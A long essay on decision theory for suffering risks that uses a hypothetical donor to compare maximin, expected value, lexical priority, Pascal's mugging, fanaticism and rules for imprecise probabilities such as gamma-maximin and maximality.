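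The Center for Reducing Suffering's anonymous essay *Non-Negligible* concedes more to the sceptics. It treats ignoring extremely small probabilities as a plausible way to avoid absurd conclusions, but argues that s-risks are more likely than that. It calls for giving them "proportional moral weight" and denies that they must eclipse every other concern.

The disagreement with people who put human extinction first is also partly about probability. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers, says it concentrates on extinction partly because it guesses that s-risks worse than extinction are much less likely than extinction itself. DiGiovanni also thinks the worst s-risks are much less likely than extinction, and says this limits the value of reducing them for anyone who expects the future to be very good.

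Daniel's claim that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction from AI is about a wider class of outcomes, so it isn't the direct contradiction it seems to be. A future can contain more severe suffering than Earth has ever seen and still, on many moral views, be better than extinction. Omar needs to know which definition of s-risk an estimate of *p* uses before he borrows it.

### Phrases that sound like maximin

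The arguments in *Avoiding the Worst*, *Facing Up to the Worst* and Daniel's piece depend on how likely the worst outcomes are, so they are not maximin arguments. All three titles suggest maximin, and Daniel's full title calls s-risks "the worst existential risks", but this wording is rhetorical.

People use the idea of "worst-case AI safety" to choose research projects. Althaus and Gloor explain it as work informed by "minimizing the probability of the worst failure modes". Maximin gives no reason to make the worst merely less likely, so this can't be an application of it. It also isn't quite the same as reducing expected suffering, because it leaves out the less extreme failures. Althaus and Gloor defend it on the practical grounds that steering away from the worst classes of outcome could be easier than getting everything exactly right with AI. The idea is therefore a rule of thumb for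 reducing expected suffering, and researchers should drop it wherever the less extreme failures turn out to matter more.

Baumann also argues that whether to focus on the worst cases depends on how expected suffering is distributed. In *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?*, he says that if the worst cases account for most expected suffering, it is worth studying specific scenarios and how to prevent them. If they don't, he recommends strategies that do good in many scenarios.

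Appeals to precaution also depend on probability, which maximin ignores. An introduction from the Center for Reducing Suffering recommends precautionary measures, meaning safeguards, for new technologies because the probability of s-risks "is not negligible".

DiGiovanni suggests promoting norms against actions that risk causing immense suffering. Someone can support a strict public norm of this kind for its expected effects, even though it might resemble maximin or Peterson's rule of excluding any option that could end in catastrophe. Similarly, a government can ban all drink-driving without believing that every drunk driver will crash.

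DiGiovanni discusses a different sort of caution, based on moral uncertainty. Severe suffering is bad on most moral views, but they differ about what is good. A donor unsure which view is right might therefore prioritise s-risks, because doing so is worthwhile on almost every view. This protects the donor against being wrong about ethics, but they still need a rule for weighing an unlikely future against a likely one.

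### The ethics of imposing risks

The clearest exception to the expected-suffering argument is Knutsson (2025), *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering*, which doesn't use maximin either. Knutsson declines to apply any general moral theory and starts from the idea that exposing other people to danger needs a justification. Bigger benefits for someone else aren't enough to justify it. The justification is harder to give when the possible harm is great, when the people at risk haven't consented, or when those who decide are also those who gain.

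Imposing a risk on others is even harder to justify when the gain is a pure benefit, one that doesn't reduce anything bad. Knutsson imagines driving fast to get an injured stranger to hospital in time to prevent chronic pain. This seems right, even though it slightly raises the risk to pedestrians. Driving the same way just to make someone's pleasure more intense would be wrong.

Knutsson then applies this to the case for settling space on a large scale to create vast numbers of happy lives. If settlement went badly, the victims would not be the people who would have been happy had it gone well, because such different futures would contain different individuals. The victims could not have consented and would have had no chance of benefiting. He concludes that measures to prevent extinction or create happy lives should generally not increase the risk of severe suffering on a large scale.

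The size of the risk matters in this argument. The drive to hospital is acceptable partly because it endangers pedestrians only a little. But multiplying harms by probabilities isn't enough to decide whether a risk is acceptable, because that also depends on the purpose of taking it. Knutsson doesn't say how small a risk has to be before a pure benefit can justify it, so it's unclear what the argument implies when the Worst future is extremely unlikely.

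It also supports a different sort of conclusion, that people who would create a danger should hold back, but Omar has created no danger and wants to know where to give his money. Knutsson recognises that the main objection to working on s-risks would be that something else deserves the resources more. He compares this work with preventing painful illness among people alive today, which usually creates little risk for anyone. To show that s-risks deserve more resources, he would still need some estimate of how much suffering each kind of work prevents.

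### Lexical priority for extreme suffering

Supporters of several moral views are easily mistaken for followers of maximin. One such view is lexical priority, which holds that no amount of lesser good can make up for an increase in extreme suffering. The name comes from dictionary order, in which the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. DiGiovanni lists lexical priority among the views that support work on s-risks, along with milder views on which a large enough benefit can outweigh suffering.

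Lexical priority only ranks outcomes, so its supporters also need a rule for choosing when they don't know which outcome will occur. If they use expected value, they first compare options by expected extreme suffering and consider everything else only to break ties.

Suppose the suffering in the Worst future is extreme and the suffering in the other two is milder. The Targeted programme reduces expected extreme suffering by 100,000 × *p* units, and the Broad programme doesn't reduce it at all. A donor who combines lexical priority with expected value chooses Targeted at any *p* above zero, because she ranks any reduction in the chance of extreme suffering above every lesser good. Even if *p* were one in a trillion, so that Targeted prevented an expected 0.0000001 units, she would prefer it to abolishing every milder pain in the Ordinary and Bad futures.

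In this comparison the lexical donor makes the same choice as Ruth. They disagree about the Prevention programme, which makes the Worst future much less likely but no less bad. The lexical donor prefers Prevention to Targeted because it reduces expected extreme suffering by about ten times as much, while Ruth still chooses Targeted. If the lexical donor used maximin instead of expected value, she would agree with Ruth here too.

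If the suffering in the Bad future is also extreme, the lexical donor has to add up extreme suffering across both futures, and she switches to the Broad programme once *p* falls below about one in 5,000. Her view ranks suffering by intensity, whereas s-risks are also defined by scale. People already suffer extremely from torture and some diseases. A supporter of lexical priority who wants to work on the far future rather than on these needs a reason to expect a larger amount of extreme suffering there, or a better chance of preventing it, and both are claims about expected amounts.

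Baumann notes that for strongly suffering-focused views such as lexical priority, whether to put reducing suffering ahead of other goals is a purely moral question, because these views never accept severe enough suffering in exchange for other goods. People with other views have to estimate how much happiness their efforts could create instead. But everyone, including supporters of lexical priority, still has to decide which suffering to work on.

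The obvious objection is that it seems wrong to leave a billion people in moderate pain to lower one person's risk of torture by one in a trillion. A defender can reply that real choices are never this simple, because moderate pain can grow into unbearable pain, and healthy, stable societies are probably better at preventing atrocities. So treating a billion people would almost certainly reduce extreme suffering more than lowering one person's risk would.

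This makes the view much easier to live by, but the moderate pain then matters only for its effects on extreme suffering. Lesser goods would count for their own sake only as a tie-break, which would hardly ever apply because two options will almost never have exactly equal effects on extreme suffering. The view will therefore not satisfy someone who thinks a billion people's pain matters in itself.

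### The worst-off individual and the worst future

Maximin is also easy to confuse with concern for whoever is worst off. Rawls's difference principle requires social inequalities to benefit the worst-off group. The British psychologist Richard Ryder's painism focuses on individuals. It holds that we can't add up the pains of different individuals, so what matters most is the pain of the one who suffers most.

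The confusion has some basis. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* cites the difference principle and the Precautionary Principle as prominent views that pay special attention to the worst case. In Rawls's thought experiment, people don't know who they will be, so the worst position in society is also the worst outcome they could face. A donor thinking about the far future, by contrast, has to compare whole futures, each with its own worst-off individual, without wondering which inhabitant she will be.

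Someone who judges futures by their worst-off individual, as painism does, might lose interest in s-risks. Suppose one future contains a single being in the worst possible agony, and another contains a trillion beings whose agony is slightly less intense. Painism ranks the first future as worse, but anyone who defines s-risks by their enormous scale would be far more worried about the second. A painist could also use either rule for risk, considering only the worst agony that might occur (maximin) or weighing each possible agony by its probability (expected value).

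Rozas raises the opposite problem for views that add suffering up. If only the total matters, a universe full of wonderful lives, each with a few minutes of very mild discomfort, could count as a serious s-risk. This is a fair objection to a definition based on total suffering alone, but the definition Knutsson quotes from Baumann's book requires severe suffering, which rules the example out. Writers on s-risks generally require both severe suffering for each victim and a vast number of victims.

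### Unequal weight for happy and miserable lives

The Asymmetry is a view in population ethics, which asks how to value the creation of new lives. It holds that creating a life with more suffering than happiness is bad, while creating one with more happiness than suffering is at best neutral. DiGiovanni also describes a less strict view, attributed to Vinding, as commonly held. On that view, each miserable life added to a miserable population is as bad as the last, but each extra happy life adds less value than the one before.

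People who accept the Asymmetry can seem to care only about the worst case. Imagine a project with a 99 per cent chance of creating a trillion happy lives and a 1 per cent chance of creating a billion miserable ones. If happy and miserable lives count equally, the project looks excellent, with an expected 990 billion happy lives against 10 million miserable ones. Under the Asymmetry, the happy lives add nothing, so only the 10 million expected miserable lives count. The unlikely bad outcome therefore determines the choice, as it would under maximin.

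A supporter of the Asymmetry who uses expected value would reject a project with a 1 per cent chance of creating a billion miserable lives, because its good outcome counts for nothing. The probability of the bad outcome still matters, though. If it fell to one in a trillion, the expected number of miserable lives would fall from 10 million to 0.001. The Asymmetry concerns the creation of new lives, and DiGiovanni points out that it doesn't require reducing suffering to take priority over making existing beings happier. If the project also cured a painful disease in people alive today, the same supporter could approve of it at the lower probability. Maximin would still rule it out, because its worst outcome would still be a billion miserable lives.

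## What does each argument imply when the worst future is very unlikely?

In the three-futures example, the Targeted programme prevents 100,000 units of suffering if the Worst future happens and none otherwise, so it reduces expected suffering by 100,000*p* units. The Broad programme prevents 2 units in the Ordinary future and 200 in the Bad one, so its expected reduction is (0.9 × 2) + (0.1 − *p*) × 200 = 21.8 − 200*p* units. The two programmes reduce expected suffering equally when *p* is about 0.00022, or 1 in 4,600.

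Omar, who reasons from expected suffering, should fund Targeted above this break-even probability and Broad below it. At his first estimate of one in a thousand, Targeted prevents an expected 100 units and Broad prevents 21.6. At one in a million, Targeted prevents 0.1 and Broad prevents 21.8, more than 200 times as much. Ruth, who uses maximin, funds Targeted at both probabilities.

Omar's first estimate was less than five times the break-even probability, so a fairly small mistake could change his choice. He would also have chosen Broad from the start if Targeted reduced the suffering in the Worst future by only 1 per cent, because the break-even probability would then be about 1 in 470. But for any fixed amount of suffering in the Worst future, there is some probability below which he stops giving that future priority.

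### When the stakes grow as the odds shrink

A less likely future could also be a worse one. Suppose each time *p* becomes ten times smaller, the suffering in the Worst future becomes a hundred times greater. The table compares the expected reductions in suffering with and without this growth.

| *p* | Targeted, with the Worst future fixed at a million units | Units in the Worst future if it grows | Targeted, with growth | Broad |
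|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 1 million | 100 | 21.6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 100 million | 1,000 | 21.8 |
| 1 in a million | 0.1 | 1 trillion | 100,000 | 21.8 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0001 | 10<sup>18</sup> | 100 million | 21.8 |

With growth, the case for Targeted gets stronger as the Worst future gets less likely. If the probability of the Worst future were one in a billion, Omar would choose Targeted even if Broad prevented a million times as much suffering as it does, although his money would almost certainly achieve nothing.

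This happens only because the suffering grows faster than the probability falls. If the suffering grew tenfold each time instead of a hundredfold, Targeted's expected reduction would stay at 100. For a very bad Worst future, the break-even probability is roughly 218 divided by the number of units of suffering it contains. If physics limited the suffering to a billion units, Omar would switch to Broad once the probability fell below about 1 in 4.6 million. Without a limit, any probability above zero can be outweighed by a large enough amount of suffering.

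Philosophers call this result fanaticism, the view that an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough benefit can outrank any certain benefit, where avoiding a harm counts as a benefit. Expected value implies this because a small probability ε of a benefit greater than *v*/ε has a higher expected value than a certain benefit of *v*.

### Pascal's mugging

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, presents it as a conversation. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for more money tomorrow. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger is honest at 1 in 1,000, so the mugger promises 2,000 times what the wallet contains. Pascal sensibly replies that a bigger promise is harder to believe, since the mugger probably doesn't have that much money.

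The mugger then says he has magical powers, and asks how likely it is that he would keep any promise he made, however generous. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger now only needs to offer a large enough reward. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal would give up one happy day for an expected 100, and because he maximises expected value, he hands over his wallet.

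Pascal's mistake may have been to give promises of every size the same probability. The EA Forum entry *Pascal's mugging* describes one proposed solution, which is to assume that the chance of being able to affect 10<sup>*n*</sup> people is only about 1 in 10<sup>*n*</sup>. Larger promises then have no greater expected value than smaller ones. But someone who adopted this rule would need overwhelming evidence to believe that they could affect a vast number of people, even if physics and history both supported that belief. If Omar adopted it, he would rule out prioritising the largest s-risks before looking at how any of them might happen.

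The philosopher Bradley Monton gives a version about preventing suffering, in which a stranger hands you a baby and asks you to torture it, saying that this will spare a huge number of creatures in a distant galaxy from terrible suffering. You think this is almost certainly false. But if the stranger names a large enough number, and your probability doesn't fall to match, torturing the baby reduces expected suffering. A moral rule against torture would settle this case, but it wouldn't help if the stranger asked for your savings instead.

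Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021) presents a version of the problem without liars or magic. A man in a pub asks for a pint, and his argument relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny but realistic chance that an everyday action could affect it.

Ruth would treat Bostrom's mugger differently. The worst result of paying him is losing the wallet for nothing, so under maximin she keeps it. In Yudkowsky's original version, the mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless he gets five dollars. If Ruth were sure that paying would stop him, she would pay, however unlikely it was that he could carry out the threat. If he might kill them anyway, paying would only add the loss of five dollars to the worst outcome, so she would refuse. Her answer depends on which outcomes are possible, not on how credible the mugger is.

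### Refusing also has a price

Monton, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Another solution is to hold that outcomes can only be so good or so bad. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that both solutions have implausible consequences.

In one thought experiment, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth 10 years that works with probability 99.9 per cent. He then offers 100 years at 99.8 per cent, and so on, each time multiplying the years by ten and cutting the probability by a thousandth of its value. Each swap looks good. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket is worth 10<sup>50,000</sup> years but has less than one chance in 10<sup>21</sup> of working, and the person dies that night.

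Beckstead and Thomas point out that the argument also works in reverse, with years of suffering:

1. One year of suffering for certain is bad, but a 99.9 per cent chance of 10 years is worse.
2. A 99.8 per cent chance of 100 years is worse again, and so is each further step of the same kind.
3. If A is worse than B, and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C.
4. So a chance of less than one in 10<sup>21</sup> of 10<sup>50,000</sup> years of suffering is worse than one year for certain.

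Anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory "reckless" if it accepts conclusions like this one, and "timid" if it denies that a large enough increase in the amount can always make up for a slight fall in the probability. A third option is to reject transitivity (premise 3), but many philosophers find that incoherent.

A limit on how bad suffering can be leads to timidity. Suppose ten billion years of suffering is very close to the limit, and someone will suffer for ten billion years if a coin lands heads, or for one hour and one second if it lands tails. You could shorten the tails outcome to one hour by lengthening the heads outcome to 10<sup>80</sup> years. If the limit means those extra years make heads barely any worse, you should make the change to spare the person one second. This reverses an example that Beckstead and Thomas give about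 happy years. They think timidity is even less plausible for suffering than for happiness, because additional bad years don't seem to become less bad as they accumulate.

A limit on the badness of the whole world also makes our reasons to act depend on places we can't affect. If distant galaxies already contained enough suffering to bring the total close to the limit, preventing an atrocity on Earth would make the world almost no better. Past suffering would matter in the same way, and it would be odd if Omar had to find out how much people suffered under the pharaohs before deciding whether to prevent future suffering. Hayden Wilkinson makes a similar objection using ancient Egypt, and defends it against critics in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

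Ignoring small probabilities creates a different problem. The Bad future has a probability of nearly 10 per cent, but it covers an enormous number of slightly different histories, each extremely unlikely. Someone who ignored every outcome below a threshold could end up ignoring all of them. Whether a risk falls below the threshold also depends on the period over which it is measured. According to the EA Forum entry, a risk of 1 in 100 per century is the same as a risk of about 1 in 5 billion per minute.

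Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ranking outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the extreme ends, except to break ties. The rule then depends much less on how we divide up outcomes, but it still has a sharp probability threshold. A chance of creating 10<sup>80</sup> good lives that falls just below the threshold would be no better than a chance of creating one good life that falls just above it, even if the two probabilities differed by only a few trillionths of a per cent.

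### The case for accepting fanaticism

Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism* (2022), argues that accepting this conclusion is better than accepting the problems that come with rejecting it. He begins with a choice between two charities. One will certainly save a life by distributing bednets. The other researches a form of computation that might allow blissful minds to live on indefinitely in the far future, with a minuscule chance that this donation makes the difference. Wilkinson shares the intuition that favours the bednets but thinks it deserves little weight, because people are bad at judging low probabilities. In one experiment, many people rated an operation with a 1 per cent risk of permanent harm as no worse than one with no risk. In another, people refused to pay anything for insurance against a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss.

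This is a good reason to be cautious about our reactions to the mugger, but it also weakens the argument from small steps. Near the end of the devil's offers, we have to judge whether ten times as many years are worth a 0.1 per cent cut in a probability of about one in 10<sup>21</sup>. If our intuitions about such probabilities are unreliable, we can't be confident about those steps either.

Wilkinson also argues from Scale Independence, the principle that if one gamble is at least as good as another, it remains so when we multiply all the amounts in both by the same number. Suppose Omar would not give up a guaranteed reduction of a billion units of suffering for a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing any amount, however large. Scale Independence then implies that he must not give up even one unit for such a chance, because if he would give up one unit for some prize, multiplying everything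 by a billion would have him give up a billion units for a larger prize. A donor who wants to resist the mugger but would still skip a cup of coffee for a tiny chance of preventing a vast atrocity therefore has to reject the principle.

Monton also objects to a common defence of expected value, which is that gains and losses average out over many repetitions. He argues that each of us lives only once and will never make enough bets at such odds to see one succeed. Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on the decisions of countless people, so even very unlikely bets will succeed for somebody. This reply works best when the bets are independent. If a million donors all try to improve the same Worst future, and *p* is one in a million, they will almost certainly all achieve nothing.

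### A dispute over catastrophic warming

Economists have debated a version of this argument in relation to climate change. Rendall (2017), in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, describes how Martin Weitzman reviewed 22 climate studies in 2009 and warned of a small but significant chance of 10 or even 20 degrees of warming. Weitzman's "dismal theorem" suggested that this small chance could count for more than all the likelier scenarios combined.

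The theorem concerns how much people should give up now to have a little more in the future. It depends on the assumptions that an extra dollar becomes more valuable without limit as people get poorer, and that the probability of extreme poverty falls only slowly as the poverty gets worse. Weitzman derived this slow fall, called a heavy tail, from the fact that we have limited evidence about how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Allowing for mistakes in our estimate of that spread makes extreme outcomes more likely.

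For example, suppose an extra dollar becomes four times as valuable each time incomes halve, and the chance that they halve *n* times is proportional to 1/*n*<sup>4</sup>. Twenty halvings are 16 times less likely than ten, but a dollar is about a million times as valuable after twenty as after ten. Twenty halvings therefore add about 65,000 times as much to the expected value of a dollar saved for the future. Still poorer cases add even more, so the expected value is infinite. If the number of halvings followed a bell curve instead, the probability would eventually fall faster than the value rose, and the expected value would be finite.

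We could also make the sum finite by limiting how poor people can become, but the answer would then depend heavily on the limit. In this example, raising the limit from 10 halvings of income to 20 multiplies the total by about 55,000. Ten halvings would already leave people with a thousandth of their income, which nobody could live on.

William Nordhaus objected that a catastrophe on this scale would require several improbable things at once. The climate would have to be unusually sensitive to emissions, the damage would have to be unusually high, and scientists and governments would have to ignore the warning signs. He also feared that anyone who accepted the theorem would "drown in a sea of anxiety" about other infinitely bad outcomes. He warned that giving such outcomes infinite weight could make it rational to start wars to prevent barely visible shifts of power in the far future.

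Weitzman answered with an analogy to fire insurance. If one adviser says you need it and another says you don't, you shouldn't toss a coin between them, even if they seem equally credible. In Rendall's numerical version, one adviser puts the yearly chance of a fire at 1 in 10,000, the other puts it at 1 in 1,000, and you think the first is 60 per cent likely to be right. Your overall probability of a fire is then 0.00046 a year, so a policy that pays $500,000 is worth about $230 a year, and you should buy it for $200. If you were 70 per cent confident in the first adviser, the policy would be worth only $185, and you shouldn't buy it at that price.

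Rendall thinks Weitzman meant a vast loss, not a literally infinite one. An infinite loss would make both cutting and raising emissions infinitely bad in expectation, because each has some chance of ending in disaster. With a finite loss, raising emissions is worse because it is much more likely to cause the disaster, and Nordhaus's doubts about the probabilities become relevant. Climate scientists can defend the claim that raising emissions is more dangerous because they understand how greenhouse gases cause warming. Omar has much less evidence about which policies make a future of vast suffering more likely.

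### When the sum has no answer

The St Petersburg gamble is the best-known gamble with an infinite expected value but only finite outcomes. A suffering version has a 1/2 chance of 2 units of suffering, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. Each of the infinitely many possibilities adds one unit to the expected total, so the gamble counts as worse than every outcome it could have. Beckstead and Thomas show that reckless theories face the same puzzle even if they don't use expected value, provided they accept that an option is at least as good as another if it does at least as well in every case.

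In other gambles, the expected value isn't even infinite. Wilkinson (2022), in *The unexpected value of the future*, discusses the Pasadena game, which pays 2 with probability 1/2, −2 with probability 1/4, 8/3 with probability 1/8, −4 with probability 1/16, and so on. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

In this order, the terms add up to about 0.69. If we take two positive terms for each negative one, the same terms add up to about 1.04, and other orders can give any total. Since the outcomes have no correct order, the game has no expected value. We therefore can't use expected value to compare it with anything, including itself.

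Wilkinson argues that humanity's future, like the game offered to Omar, has no expected value. We have some chance of surviving past the point where our evidence supports any specific predictions. He describes one model of what might happen after that, in which civilisation consists of separate clusters that can reproduce, and argues that we don't know the model is wrong. Even a small probability of a prospect with no expected value leaves the whole future without one, in which case no action open to us would be better than any other.

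Wilkinson takes this as a reason to extend expected value theory, since he thinks no existing extension can handle the prospects we face. He also considers risk-sensitive theories, which could remove the problem.

Omar avoids part of the difficulty because he counts only suffering. All the terms in his sum have the same sign, so their order doesn't affect the total, which is either finite or infinite. An infinite total would still be a serious problem. If the Worst future had infinite expected suffering, the Targeted programme would prevent a tenth of it, which is also infinite, while Broad would prevent about 22 units. Omar would then choose Targeted at any *p* above zero, as Ruth does.

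The same thing happens if a single outcome could contain infinite suffering. Beckstead and Thomas show that anyone who is reckless about finite amounts must also rank any chance of an infinite amount above every finite amount. Such a person would change this ranking only if the infinite outcome were proved impossible.

### Are s-risks really that unlikely?

Many people who work on s-risks would say that they don't need to settle any of this, because the probabilities they deal with aren't tiny. The Center for Reducing Suffering argues this in *Non-Negligible*, mainly on the grounds that vast suffering could come about in many separate ways, such as factory farming on a cosmic scale, permanent authoritarian rule or the mistreatment of digital minds. We have to avoid all of these to avoid an s-risk, and if digital minds turned out to be impossible, the other dangers would remain.

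If ten independent pathways each have a 0.1 per cent chance of leading to an s-risk, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999<sup>10</sup>, or about 1 per cent.

The pathways may share causes, though, which can lower their combined probability. Suppose all ten require a civilisation that spreads through space. If this has a 10 per cent chance of happening, and each pathway then has a 1 per cent chance, the combined probability is still about 0.96 per cent. But suppose the shared cause is a cruel and permanent world government. If this has a 0.2 per cent chance of arising, and each pathway then has a 50 per cent chance, each pathway again has a probability of 0.1 per cent, but the combined probability is only about 0.2 per cent. If the pathways always occur together, it is 0.1 per cent.

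Shared causes can therefore reduce the total by a factor of ten at most. The estimates for the individual pathways matter more. If each had a probability of one in a billion, ten of them would total only one in 100 million. Dividing one pathway into ten more specific ones wouldn't raise the total, because each would be less likely than the original.

The essay's other arguments bear on those individual estimates. Cruelty, indifference and natural processes have all caused enormous suffering before, so an s-risk would require suffering on a new scale but no new kind of motive. Technology creates new ways to cause harm, including unforeseen ones, and a larger population means more potential victims. These are good reasons not to treat an s-risk as a fantasy like the mugger's magic, but they don't establish whether its probability is 1 per cent or one in 100,000, and the essay accepts that nobody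 can calculate it precisely. Technology and moral concern could also reduce suffering, as Gloor assumes in arguing about the future without an s-risk.

The published figure of at least 0.001, which Rozas attributes to Baumann, is well above Omar's break-even probability of 0.00022, but it covers s-risks in general. If Omar divided 0.001 equally among ten pathways that couldn't occur together, each would have a probability of 0.0001. A version of the Targeted programme that worked on only one pathway would then reduce expected suffering by 10 units, less than half as much as Broad. The argument from many pathways gives more reason to worry about s-risks, but it favours work that helps with several pathways at once.

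### The chance of making a difference

A particular donor may have little chance of preventing even a likely s-risk. Suppose *p* is 1 per cent, and a project has a 1 in 10,000 chance of turning the Worst future into the Ordinary one if the Worst would otherwise happen. The project then has a one in a million chance of making this difference. It reduces expected suffering by about 1 unit, while the Broad programme reduces it by 19.8. To match Broad, the project would need about a 1 in 500 chance of success. However, Broad's figure assumes that the programme always works, and a fair comparison would allow for its failures too.

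Gregory Lewis, in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* (2022), argues that a chance of one in a million is no reason to suspect a Pascal's mugging. Pilots train for engine failures, although a jet engine fails about once in 400,000 hours of flight and fewer than one flight in a million has a fatal crash caused by engine failure. Astronomers watch for asteroids that could devastate the planet, although the chance of such an impact is between one in a million and one in 10 million per century. People vote in elections with tens of millions of voters, although each may have less than a one in a million chance of deciding the result. We don't usually think these people are being fooled.

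Small chances can add up here too, as they did for the foundation that ignored every small risk of catastrophe. Lewis's rough estimate is that crossing a road without looking might cause a serious injury about eight times in a million, but never looking would carry a much larger risk over a lifetime. Similarly, 10,000 projects, each with slightly less than a one in a million chance of preventing an s-risk, could together have a chance of nearly 1 per cent. A donor who ignored every project below one in a million would reject them all, even if the combined chance was well worth the cost.

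One reader replied to Lewis that the evidence for a probability matters more than its size. A one-in-a-trillion chance based on good astronomical data can be worth acting on, while a similar figure that someone has more or less made up could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Another reader said that estimating whether a year of their own AI safety research would prevent a catastrophe might involve multiplying five quantities, each uncertain by a factor of ten, so the result could vary by a factor of 100,000. With that much uncertainty, Omar's estimate that a project has a one in a million chance of preventing the Worst future might mean anything from about 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 300 million.

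## What if the probabilities cannot be pinned down?

Omar has used a single number for *p*, but he may not be able to defend any one number. He might be confident that the Worst future has a probability of at most one in a thousand, yet have no reason to prefer 0.0005 to 0.00005. He could keep the whole range from 0 to 0.001 instead of choosing one value. Philosophers represent this state of mind with a set of probability functions, each of which gives every possible future a precise probability. Omar's set contains one function for each value of *p* that his evidence doesn't rule out.

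This is different from having no probabilities at all. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) uses Daniel Ellsberg's example of an urn with 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the rest are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing black could be anything from 0 to 2/3, but the probability of drawing red is exactly 1/3. Someone with no probabilities would know only that all three colours were possible. Omar's position is similar to the urn case, because he can't give a figure for *p* but knows that it is no higher than 0.001 and that the Ordinary future has a probability of 0.9.

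Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability for black can justify both choices, since the first suggests that black is less likely than red and the second that it is more likely. These people are ambiguity averse, meaning they prefer bets with known odds.

Omar could try to get back to a single probability by averaging. If he treated every value from 0 to 0.001 as equally likely, the average would be 0.0005 and he would fund the Targeted programme. But he could just as well treat every order of magnitude from one in a billion to one in a thousand as equally likely. The average would then be about 0.00007, and he would fund Broad. If his evidence doesn't favour either way of averaging, he needs a rule that works with the whole set of probabilities.

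### Choosing by the worst expectation

The best-known rule of this kind is to maximise the minimum expected value, which the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out in 1989. Its other name is gamma-maximin. For each option, we work out the expected value under every probability function in the set and keep the lowest. We then

choose the option A with the highest min EV<sub>P</sub>(A),

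where the minimum runs over all the probability functions P in the set. As Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, explains, this is the same as maximising expected value if the set contains only one function. If the set excludes no probabilities at all, it is the same as maximin, because the lowest expected value of an option is then the value of its worst outcome.

In the three-futures example, both programmes look worst when *p* is at the top of its range, so Omar only has to compare them at that value.

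| Highest *p* in the range | Expected suffering with Targeted | Expected suffering with Broad | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9,099 | 10,079 | Targeted |
| 0.001 | 1,008 | 1,086 | Targeted |
| 0.0001 | 199 | 187 | Broad |

Omar's choice therefore depends on the highest probability he takes seriously. He funds Targeted if it is above about 0.00022, the same break-even probability as before, and Broad if it is below. To fund Targeted, he only has to be unable to rule out a probability that high, even if he doesn't believe the Worst future is that likely. This makes focusing on the worst futures much easier to justify than it is under ordinary expected value, though Omar can still switch to Broad if research lowers the top of the range below that threshold.

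Unlike maximin, gamma-maximin also gives a reason to make the Worst future less likely. Suppose the Prevention programme again divides *p* by a thousand. If *p* could be as high as 0.001, the highest expected suffering is about 109 units with Prevention and 1,008 with Targeted, so Omar would fund Prevention, although Ruth still wouldn't.

Mogensen's main objection is that the rule is too pessimistic, since it makes us act as if the worst estimate for each option were correct. "Rationality surely does not require such extreme pessimism", he writes, though it may permit it. The rule can also give us a reason to avoid information. Suppose the probability that digital minds can suffer is anywhere from 10 to 90 per cent, and a fair coin is about to be tossed. A bet pays $100 if the coin lands heads and they can suffer, or if it lands tails and they can't. The chance of winning is one half whatever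 the truth about digital minds, so under gamma-maximin the bet is worth $50 and we should prefer it to a sure $40. But after seeing the coin, whichever way it lands, we would prefer the $40, because the lowest chance of winning is then 10 per cent. So before the toss we should be willing to pay not to see the result.

The answer can also depend on how Omar describes the outcomes. So far he has compared the suffering that would remain under each programme. If he instead compared the suffering each would prevent, the worst probability for Targeted would be *p* = 0, where it prevents nothing, while Broad always prevents at least 21.6 units. He would then fund Broad, using the same evidence and the same rule. Pessimism here favours Targeted if it is about the world and Broad if it is about his own influence. Deep uncertainty alone doesn't tell him which kind of pessimism is right.

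### Giving the best expectation some weight

A less pessimistic rule, alpha-maximin, adapts an idea of the economist Leonid Hurwicz. It scores each option by a weighted average of its worst and best expectations, with weight α on the worst and 1 − α on the best. Setting α to 1 gives gamma-maximin. For the range from 0 to 0.001, the scores in units of suffering are

Targeted: 1,008α + 109(1 − α)

Broad: 1,086α + 87(1 − α)

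and the lower score is better. Omar funds Targeted if α is above about 0.22. A fairly optimistic person could therefore still choose it.

But it isn't clear what should determine α. Both programmes look worst at the same value of *p* and best at the same value, so choosing α = 0.1 has the same effect here as setting *p* to 0.0001. Omar declined to pick a value for *p* because any choice seemed arbitrary, but by picking α he would in effect be picking *p*. He could defend his choice of α as an attitude to uncertainty rather than a belief about the world, but two donors with the same evidence and different attitudes would have no way to resolve their disagreement.

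### Maximality

Omar could instead accept that his evidence doesn't settle the question. Under the maximality rule, an option is permissible unless some other option has a higher expected value under every probability function in the set. If his evidence only narrows *p* to between 0 and 0.001, Broad is better at the low end and Targeted at the high end, so he may fund either. Doing nothing is impermissible, because Broad is better at every value in the range. If the range were 0 to 0.0001, only Broad would be permissible, and if it were 0.0005 to 0.001, only Targeted would be.

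With the wide range, maximality therefore permits a focus on the worst futures but doesn't require it. Omar could fund Targeted, but funding Broad wouldn't be a mistake either.

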